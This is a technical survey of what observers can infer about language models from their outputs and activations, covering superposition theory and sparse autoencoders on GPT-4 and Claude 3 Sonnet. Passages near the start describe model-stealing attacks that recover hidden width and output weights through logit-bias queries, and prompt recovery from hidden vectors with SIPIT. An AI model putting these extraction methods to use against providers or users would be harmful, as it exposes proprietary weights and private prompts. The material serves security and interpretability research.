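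Counting the dimensions of a model's outputs can overestimate or underestimate its width. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs can only add dimensions. Carlini and colleagues counted only 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. They found all 768 when they ran the model at higher numerical precision, because about a dozen were so weak that ordinary rounding had hidden them. This undercount is an instrument limit, since more precise arithmetic removes it.

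The observer cannot recover the output matrix exactly, however precise her readings are. If the provider in the four-token example doubled the first number in every hidden vector and halved the first weight in every row, all the scores would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore recover the matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

The observer can narrow down the output matrix because most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before applying the matrix. The possible vectors then lie on a sphere, which the matrix stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the scores determines the matrix except for a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, report that the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the hidden vector's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by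 64. They fitted the ellipsoid for a model of width 64 and consider it infeasible to do so for production models with known methods. A faster algorithm might make it feasible, but the rotation would remain unknown because a rotated model gives the same outputs on every prompt.

### What the providers changed, and what lies deeper

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The changes seem to have made the attack harder but not impossible. An observer who gets no log-probabilities can still adjust the bias until a token becomes the model's first choice. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query before. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that users of OpenAI's interfaces could still find any token's log-probability using the bias setting.

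Providers could also mislead the observer about a model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 by adding output weights that multiplied random noise. The observer's estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the architecture that she cannot check from outside.

But the scores can reveal changes that a provider has not announced. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if a model's scores change but still span the same subspace, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), even a model's ranking of the tokens carries a signature, and any change to the weights alters it.

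Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack from the last layer to earlier ones, where the computation is no longer linear. Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the outputs may not contain the missing information. His toy network has a hidden vector 64 numbers wide, but its inputs vary along only 8 directions. The block below the output layer has a first weight matrix of 32 × 64 = 2,048 numbers, and 32 × 56 = 1,792 of these act only on directions that no input uses. Changing those 87.5 per cent of the weights would not affect any output. Adding two neurons that cancel each other out would also leave the outputs unchanged, so an observer could not tell whether the block had 32 neurons or 34.

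The high percentage comes from Khilar's choice of 8 input directions, so it is not an estimate for real models. The hidden weights have no effect on anything the toy network does with its possible inputs. An observer can therefore predict its behaviour without knowing them, but can't find out from its outputs how the network is built.

### Directions that the output map sends to zero

With the same vocabulary of four and width of two, an output matrix with rows (1, 1), (2, 2), (0, 0) and (−1, −1) produces scores that depend only on the sum of the two activations. The hidden vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2) both produce the scores (3, 6, 0, −3). The difference between these vectors is (2, −2), and its dot product with every row is zero. The set of all vectors with this property is called the null space of the matrix.

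An observer who sees only these scores would conclude that the layer was one number wide. She also could not tell which of the two vectors produced the scores.

Ishii, Gautam and colleagues (2026) state the general limit in *Platonic Projection Structures*. If two hidden vectors differ only by a vector in the null space, no method that works solely from the output can distinguish them. The proof takes one line. For an output matrix W, a hidden vector z and a vector u in the null space,

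W(z + u) = Wz + Wu = Wz.

This is ordinary linear algebra, as Ishii and colleagues largely acknowledge. They call their proposition "algebraically straightforward" and its mathematical ingredients classical, but claim novelty for using the result as a general framework for what an observer can learn about a representation. Their proposition doesn't cover softmax, but the limit still holds after softmax is applied, because equal scores give equal probabilities. Softmax also hides any change in the representation that raises every score by the same amount, because the probabilities stay the same.

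Their experiments add little support for the limit itself. In one, they moved a vector in an eight-dimensional space along the four directions that their observation map sends to zero. The output stayed constant to machine precision, as the algebra guarantees. In another, which is more useful as a warning, they hid a variable from the observation map and applied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among its possible causes. SHAP gave the variable almost no credit, although changing it before the projection changed the output.

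Something similar happens in real models. In the larger models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the output matrix had full rank, so its null space contained only the zero vector. But a full-rank matrix can still shrink vectors in some directions so much that researchers call those directions an effective null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly into this space but still strongly influence the output.

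Activations that the output matrix ignores can still affect the output because the model rescales the vector before multiplying it by the matrix. Suppose the matrix uses only the first of two activations. Rescaling (3, 0) to length one gives (1, 0), but rescaling (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8). The second activation has shrunk the first from 1 to 0.6, which brings the scores closer together and makes the model less confident.

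*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this route in GPT-2 Medium. Switching off three such neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3 per cent but changed the prediction error by only 0.1 per cent. In a version of the model without the rescaling step, switching them off left the prediction error almost unchanged. The null-space limit therefore applies to the vector after rescaling, and a neuron that writes into the null space before that point can still affect what the observer sees.

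### Ranking hidden directions by their effect

A direction can also reach the output weakly, which a yes-or-no test such as Kalman's does not measure. Moon (2025), a control engineer, proposes a graded measure in *From Black-Box to White-Box*. He takes one input and approximates the network around it by a linear system with two tables. B describes how strongly each hidden activation responds to small changes in the input, and C describes how strongly each output responds to small changes in the hidden activations. He forms the product

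M = (BB<sup>T</sup>)(C<sup>T</sup>C),

where T means that rows and columns trade places. The eigenvectors of M are directions that M only stretches or shrinks, and the square root of each one's stretching factor, its Hankel singular value, ranks how much of the input's effect on the output passes along it.

Moon tested the method on two networks, one with four hidden neurons and one with six. In the larger network, the leading direction had a value of 0.198 and the next 0.003, so one direction accounted for nearly all the local effect. At a different input, where several neurons hardly responded, the leading value fell to 0.060 and the direction shifted towards other neurons. The ranking is therefore valid only near the input where it was calculated.

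The scores for individual neurons are harder to interpret. Moon's C counts only direct effects on the output, so every neuron in the first hidden layer has an observability of zero by definition. Yet in both networks, the neuron with the highest importance score is in that layer. The smaller network has a single input, so M has only one direction with a non-zero value, and that direction is B. The neurons' order of importance therefore depends only on how strongly they respond to the input, and C affects only the scale of the scores.

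The method also requires the weights, because Moon calculates B and C from them. An outside observer therefore couldn't use it to find what she was missing, but someone inside the company could use it to estimate what she was likely to miss. Moon presents it as a starting point and expects large models to need approximations.

### Different prompts, different hidden vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts, a standard language model gives every prompt a different hidden vector at the last token, so the vector identifies the whole prompt.

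The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of choices with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct weights that separate the prompts. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of falling in the zero-volume set. Training doesn't move them there either, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of weights but almost never flattens them. Since the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

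The theorem does not cover some networks, such as those that replace negative sums with zero, because that operation is not smooth enough. Giving two tokens the same starting vector also forces a collision. The theorem gives no minimum distance between the vectors, which an observer needs to tell them apart when instruments have limited precision.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose last-token vectors are less than 0.000001 apart. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. The tests covered a tiny share of all possible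 prompts, so they show only that collisions are rare among ordinary texts and their near neighbours.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt one token at a time. This is possible because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first observed vector, then moves on to the next position. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take 50,000<sup>20</sup>. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It tolerates errors in the observed vectors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates, and it also succeeded on two larger models with weights rounded to four bits.

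This observer has far more access than a customer, because SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of a layer and the model's weights to test its candidates. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### Why the results agree

The injectivity theorem concerns the map from prompts to hidden vectors, and the null-space limit concerns the map from hidden vectors to scores. A model can therefore give every prompt a distinct hidden vector and then discard part of that vector when it computes the scores.

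How much an observer can learn from the outputs also depends on what she already knows. The output matrix in the earlier example preserves only the sum of two activations. If only three prompts are possible, with hidden vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5), the sums are 3, 2 and 5. An observer who has the weights can calculate these vectors in advance, match the scores to a prompt, and recover the full vector, including the part that the matrix sent to zero. Without the weights, she has no such list, and the scores for (3, 0) could equally have come from (1, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 3.

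The results also assume different levels of precision. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem for exact real numbers, and there are infinitely many of these between any two values. Activations in an actual model have a fixed number of bits, which is why the 81,920-bit vector discussed earlier could not distinguish all long prompts. The null-space limit doesn't depend on precision, because zero times any number is zero however many digits the observer can read.

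An observer who has only the outputs therefore cannot overcome this limit with more queries or a better decoder. But the limit comes from the access the provider has granted. Once the provider releases the weights, the observer can run the prompt herself and read (3, 0) directly from the last layer. Bengio's prediction also covers researchers who already have the weights, so it needs a different argument.

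## Reading more features than a layer has dimensions

An observer who has the weights can read every activation in a hidden layer, so she no longer loses information to the null space of the output matrix. But she usually wants to know which features the activations represent, and there may be far more features than activations. If so, the map from features to activations also has a null space and can lose information. How much she can recover depends on her decoder, and mathematicians have worked out that dependence in detail.

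### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on made-up features, so they knew in advance which features there were to find. Each input was a list of feature values, and each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplied this list by a table of weights W to get a shorter hidden vector, and was trained to rebuild the list from that vector. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. To rebuild the list, the network took the dot product of the hidden vector with each feature's direction, added a constant to each result, and applied a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

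In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 dimensions. Without the final ReLU, it kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five of them along overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Rare features can share a dimension because they are seldom active together, and the ReLU can remove the weak false signal that one causes in another's score. Elhage and colleagues said this clearly demonstrated that superposition occurs in neural networks, but that it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

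*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, groups the later theory by class of decoder. It adopts a definition in which a set of features is in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The same layer can therefore meet the definition with one class of decoder but not with another.

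### Two features in one activation

The smallest example in the survey has two features, f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer has a single activation, h = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub>. With p = 0.05, the possible cases are:

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU decoder's f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> | Best linear estimate of f<sub>1</sub> |
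|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| f<sub>1</sub> only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| f<sub>2</sub> only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder reads f<sub>1</sub> as ReLU(h) and f<sub>2</sub> as ReLU(−h), and it makes a mistake only when both features are active. Shi and colleagues score decoders by R<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. The error here is p<sup>2</sup> and the variance is p(1 − p), so

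R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − p<sup>2</sup>/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

No linear decoder can exceed 0.5, however rare the features are. A linear estimate of f<sub>1</sub> is a multiple of h plus a constant, so it changes as much with f<sub>2</sub> as with f<sub>1</sub>. An observer who trained a linear probe on this layer might conclude that it represents f<sub>1</sub> poorly, even though a slightly different decoder would recover f<sub>1</sub> almost perfectly.

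No decoder can remove the rest of the error, because h is 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is. At h = 0, an observer's best guess is a small positive number instead of 0, which raises R<sup>2</sup> from 0.9474 to 0.9475. Anyone who reads only h can therefore raise R<sup>2</sup> from 0.5 to 0.947 by choosing a better decoder, but can't recover the last 0.05 or so. The ReLU decoder's advantage also depends on the features being rare, and it does worse than the linear decoder if p is above one third.

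### Three features in a plane

The next example has two activations and three features. The feature directions are the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To decode a vector, the observer takes its dot product with each direction and applies a ReLU to each result.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Scores | After the ReLU |
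|---|---|---|---|
| f<sub>1</sub> | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers the exact value of any feature that is active alone. When two are active, it identifies both but halves their values. A better decoder can correct this if the observer knows that features are never negative and that at most two are active at once, because only the values (1, 1, 0) could then have produced the vector (0.5, 0.87).

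But if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues call this a collision and point out that no decoder can separate the two patterns.

When features outnumber dimensions, collisions are possible because the null space of the table W contains non-zero vectors. In this example the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), and adding any of them to the feature values leaves the activations unchanged. The observer can always identify the pattern only if no two patterns that actually occur collide. If at most k features are active on any input, two patterns differ in at most 2k places, so they can collide only if the null space contains a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. A layer whose directions rule out such a vector has no collisions among these patterns, even if it represents a million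 features.

### How much the directions have to overlap

A collision is total, but overlapping directions also cause milder interference, in which the other active features add a little to each score. A bound that Welch published in 1974 gives the least possible overlap. Among d directions of length one in a layer of width m, at least one pair must have a dot product whose size is at least

√((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

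To see why, we can put the dot products of all pairs into a square table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues add up to d. The directions have only m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are non-zero, and their squares must add up to at least d<sup>2</sup>/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the table's entries. Subtracting the squares on the diagonal shows that the squares of the other d(d − 1) entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m, and the largest of these squares is at least their average.

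For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly. For a million features in a layer 5,120 activations wide, it is only 0.014, and a billion features would hardly raise it, since it can never exceed 1/√m when d is larger than m. Reading along directions other than the features' own does not lower the bound. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that it holds for every linear readout that responds with strength 1 to its own feature.

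How much an overlap of 0.014 matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose that each of the million features is 1 with probability 0.00001 and 0 otherwise, so that about ten are active at a time, and that their directions are random. The interference in each score then has a variance of about 10/5,120, or 0.002. That is about 200 times the variance of the feature itself, because the feature is nearly always 0. A bound in the survey implies that the average R<sup>2</sup> of a linear decoder can't exceed m/d when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. This limit is 0.5 for two features in one activation and about 0.005 here.

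An observer who only checks whether each score is above 0.5 will still make almost no mistakes. The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so it would have to be eleven times its usual size to turn a 0 into a 1. Borobia and colleagues therefore distinguish recovering the features' exact values from identifying which features are active. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can recover all the exact values at once, but a linear score and a threshold can be enough to identify the active features, so a very low R<sup>2</sup> is weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

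### How wide the layer has to be

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how wide a layer must be for an observer to read d features when at most k of them are active. They distinguish the claim that the layer represents features linearly, as a sum of directions, from the claim that a linear decoder can read them. Researchers had often conflated the two, but the paper shows that the second can require a much wider layer.

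A width of order k<sup>2</sup> log d is enough for one fixed linear map to recover every feature to within a fixed error ε, for every possible choice of k active features with values between −1 and 1. In the worst case, all the interference in a score has the same sign, so each active feature may contribute at most ε/k. Random directions have overlaps that small if the width is of order log d/(ε/k)<sup>2</sup>.

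Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer choice of directions would help much, since any such linear map requires a width of at least the order of

(k<sup>2</sup>/log k) × log(d/k).

The proof considers the table of every probe's response to every feature. The table's rank cannot exceed the layer's width, and a 2003 result by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with large diagonal entries must have a large entry elsewhere. Applying this to every sufficiently large subset of the features shows that interfering pairs are common. Some probe must therefore respond noticeably to at least 2k other features, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates those k features makes that probe's reading wrong.

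The lower bound holds when ε is above √5 × k<sup>3/2</sup>/√d, which is about 0.07 for k = 10 and a million features. The survey's version of the bound also requires ε to be below 0.5, k to be at most on the order of log d, and d to be large.

Sparse optimisation needs much less width. This kind of decoder takes a hidden vector and finds the list of feature values that could have produced it and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the plane, for example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) could have come from (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) or (3, 3, 2), and if values cannot be negative, the decoder picks the first. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed in 2006 that this method exactly recovers every list with at most k active features from a width of order k log(d/k). The directions have to satisfy restricted isometry, which roughly means that every small group of them is nearly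 perpendicular. Suitable random directions satisfy it with high probability.

With ten active features out of a million, natural logarithms and all constants set to one, the formulas give these widths:

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Formula | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map (enough) | Every set of k features | k<sup>2</sup> log d | 1,380 |
| One fixed linear map (needed) | Every set of k features | (k<sup>2</sup>/log k) log(d/k) | 500 |
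| One fixed linear map (enough) | A typical set of k features | k log d | 138 |
| Sparse optimisation (enough) | Every set of k features | k log(d/k) | 115 |

These figures are orders of magnitude, not predictions. With ε at 0.5, the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof raise the 1,380 to about 22,100. For sparse recovery, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses k log(d/k) only as a natural unit of width and says that nobody knows the exact constant in general. The comparison is most useful for showing how the figures grow with k. At k = 100, the figure for a linear map that handles every set rises a hundredfold to 138,000, while the figure for sparse optimisation rises eightfold to about 920.

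The row for typical sets comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), which fixes a set of active features and draws the directions at random. The interference terms then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k. With an error of 0.5, no noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a width of about 1,530 for the same ten features. A layer 5,120 activations wide satisfies this condition but falls well short of the 22,100 that guarantees success on every set. Much of the difference between k<sup>2</sup> and k therefore comes from requiring success on rare, unlucky combinations. An observer who only wants to describe ordinary behaviour may not care about these, but one who is looking for a rare failure, or expects an adversary to choose the inputs, has more reason to want the stronger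 guarantee.

Adding a ReLU to the linear map doesn't change how the worst-case width grows. Garg and colleagues show that if a probe with a bias and a rising activation function can tell whether a feature is active, then a linear score with a threshold can too, and their lower bound already covers thresholds. The ReLU worked in the two-feature example because it only had to remove interference from one other feature. When k features push a score in the same direction, their total can look just like a real signal, so the observer has to find out which other features are active before she can subtract their contributions. Sparse optimisation does this by considering all the features together.

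### Why width alone sets no limit

None of these widths limits what a layer can hold. With perfect precision, a single activation can store any number of on-off features. For example, if h = f<sub>1</sub> + 2f<sub>2</sub> + 4f<sub>3</sub>, the eight possible patterns give the values 0 to 7, and the observer can read the features off as binary digits, so h = 5 means that f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> are active. A fourth feature would get the weight 8, a fifth 16, and so on. This representation is still linear, but it needs a nonlinear decoder, and even a small error in h can give a wrong answer. Whether the layer can hold a hundred features this way depends on how precisely it stores h.

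A proper limit therefore needs an assumption about precision or noise. If each activation lies between −R and R, and the observer can distinguish values only when they are at least δ apart, then m activations can take at most (1 + 2R/δ)<sup>m</sup> distinguishable patterns. There are about 2.8 × 10<sup>53</sup> possible combinations of ten active features out of a million, so identifying one takes about 178 bits. This requires at least 12 activations if each carries 16 usable bits, or at least 113 if noise leaves each with only three distinguishable levels.

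Greater precision can also let an observer use fewer activations at the expense of more computing time. Suppose that ten features are active, each with any real value. In exact arithmetic, 20 activations are enough to determine them if any 20 of the directions are linearly independent, because no two patterns can then produce the same activations. But a brute-force search would have to try up to 2.8 × 10<sup>53</sup> sets of ten, and a small error in the activations might lead to the wrong set. The extra width in the compressed-sensing theorem makes a fast and stable decoder possible.

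### Storing features and computing with them

A layer that only stored features could in principle hold a number exponential in its width. But networks also compute new features from old ones, such as "French and a question" from "French" and "a question". Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for certain families of tasks, computing d′ features takes at least on the order of √(d′ log d′) neurons, whereas storing them takes only on the order of log d′ dimensions.

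Adler and Shavit prove their lower bound on the number of neurons by counting tasks. In one family of tasks, the network must rearrange its features in a given order. Specifying an order for a million features takes about 18.5 million bits, which the weights must contain. If a layer of n neurons has n<sup>2</sup> weights with one bit each, n must be at least 4,300. With 16 bits per weight, the minimum is about 1,075. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes, and a version of it covers networks that are allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute the logical AND of chosen pairs of features with only slightly more neurons than the bound requires.

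This is partly good news for an observer, because it implies that a layer with n neurons can compute at most about n<sup>2</sup>/log n features, or roughly two million for a layer of 5,120 neurons with the constant set to one. That is a long list, but its length is comparable to the number of weights and not exponential in the width. Shi and colleagues caution that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, given the right weights. A network built for one task may need far fewer neurons.

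The number also depends on what counts as computing. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, gave every AND its own output unit and asked only how wide the stored vector had to be. With random directions, a width of order k log d is enough to read the ANDs of all pairs of features. For k = 10 active features out of d = 1,000,000, their formulas give widths between about 1,370 and 2,580, depending on how they set the threshold and whether they require the expected number of errors to vanish or only every output to be right with high probability. The formulas are approximations for large k, so they may be inaccurate at k = 10. Reading all the pairs this way would take 500 billion output units, whereas Adler and Shavit's networks also have to pack their outputs into a limited number of neurons.

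Observers can mistake readable combinations of features for computed ones. According to the survey, Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 that suitable random networks already make the AND of every pair of features readable from their activations. Finding "French and a question" with a probe in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put that combination there.

It is also unclear how readily training finds the codes that theorists construct. The survey describes a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that it beat a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that the target accidentally mixed features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network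 on the clean target but penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which gives large errors more weight. This network did share its neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. So training can produce such a code, but in this case whether it did depended on the error measure.

### Which assumptions hold in trained networks

The collisions are the only cases that no decoder can resolve, and it isn't clear that they matter in a trained language model. Features are properties of the input text, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard language model almost surely gives every prompt its own vector. In exact arithmetic, an observer with unlimited decoding power could therefore identify the prompt from the vector and work out every feature from the text. But the success of such a flexible decoder would reveal little about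 the network itself. This is a reason to study restricted decoders, though their failures show only the limits of the chosen class of tools.

The restricted results depend on a model of the layer that researchers haven't confirmed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and neurons that respond to several things do not prove it. Most tests have used features that the experimenters invented. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which starts from a layer of 8,192 neurons whose sparse features emerged from training on ordinary text. A layer with an eighth as many neurons learned to imitate it with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This supports the idea that a small dense layer can reproduce most of what a large sparse one computes, though the experimenters imposed the compression.

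The theory also assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions, but the survey cites evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. The number of features active at once in a real layer is also unknown, and the widths above depend on it more than on any other number.

There is also some evidence against the convenient assumption that directions are random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 tables of directions from published models and tools, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. For each, they calculated the mean squared interference under the best linear readout. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of the theoretical minimum, while the published tables exceeded it by 0.6 to 20 per cent. When enough features are active together, there is at least one that no linear rule with a threshold can be guaranteed to read.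 The published tables reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random tables of the same shape. This is a worst-case measure, so ordinary inputs may cause no trouble. The excess interference seems to come from what the models have learned, because autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model were close to the minimum.

Real features also tend to occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may point in similar directions, so each helps an observer read the other. The same overlap could mislead the observer into reading "December" in a text about Christmas in July.

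Vompa raises the possibility that a network could use features packed too tightly for an observer's linear probe to resolve. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out step-by-step sparse decoding over several layers, which might let them do this. Nobody has shown that trained models do. If they do, the observer would need a decoder at least as strong as the model's own. Such decoders exist when she knows the feature directions, as all the widths given here assume. In a trained network she has to estimate the directions from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

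## Sparse autoencoders on large language models and what they leave unexplained

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a small one-layer language model into interpretable features. Anthropic interpretability researcher Chris Olah then said he was "now very optimistic" about superposition and called it "primarily an engineering problem", according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he raised a new worry that a large part of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

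The two statements are compatible. Olah's 2023 statement was about whether anyone could separate overlapping features at all. By 2024 he was discussing features too rare for any affordable autoencoder to find, and he left open whether a far more efficient method might find them. Between the two statements, OpenAI and Anthropic had trained autoencoders on their own commercial models and could measure how much the autoencoders missed.

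### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers, and it learns from another network's activations without any labels. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each entry in a large dictionary. Each of these units is called a latent, to distinguish it from a feature of the network, which it may or may not match. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂:

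z = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>x + b)
x̂ = W<sub>d</sub>z + c

If every direction has length one, training adjusts the weights and constants to make

|x − x̂|<sup>2</sup> + λ(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub>)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second makes active latents costly, so that training, like sparse optimisation, prefers values with a small sum.

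Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild the vector as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution, which uses only one active latent. In the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8) was the direction for "French", so this latent would have matched that feature.

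The penalty also shrinks the values. With λ = 1, the best value for the third latent is 4.5, because lowering it from 5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), and the reconstruction error is (0.3, 0.4). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each token.

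Researchers usually report the squared error as a share of the variance in the activations. Even when this share is low, the latents may not match the network's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with latents pointing in every direction, could rebuild any vector from a single latent without revealing any structure.

### The 2024 runs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

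Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

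Many of the latents in the larger Claude dictionaries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share never active | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

This waste is largely an engineering problem. OpenAI's team reduced the inactive share to 7 per cent in its 16-million-latent dictionary by changing the starting weights and adding a loss term that trains inactive latents.

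One test of how much the missing variance mattered was to replace GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions and let the rest of the model run. Its predictions were then about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. A more common measure compares the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction with the increase caused by setting the whole layer to zero. By that measure, the same autoencoder looks almost perfect, recovering 98.2 per cent of the loss, but zeroing the layer damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

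Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the error for a dictionary of n latents with k active at a time. Their formula is the sum of a part that shrinks as n grows and a part that depends only on k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

With k = 128 and 16 million latents, this gives an unexplained share of about 23 per cent. A dictionary a hundred times larger would reduce it to 20 per cent, and one of unlimited size to 18 per cent. The last two figures extrapolate well beyond the dictionaries that anyone trained, but if the fitted trend holds, increasing size alone would help little.

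### Rare concepts and the cost of finding them

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. To find out why, they checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common ones nearly always had their own latent, and rare ones usually did not. The chance of finding one passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents in use. If that pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion latents in use.

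A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even though a researcher searching the dictionary would find no latent for New York City.

Olah roughly estimated how many features were still missing. The largest dictionary had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and each place gets its own feature, the model must have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found.

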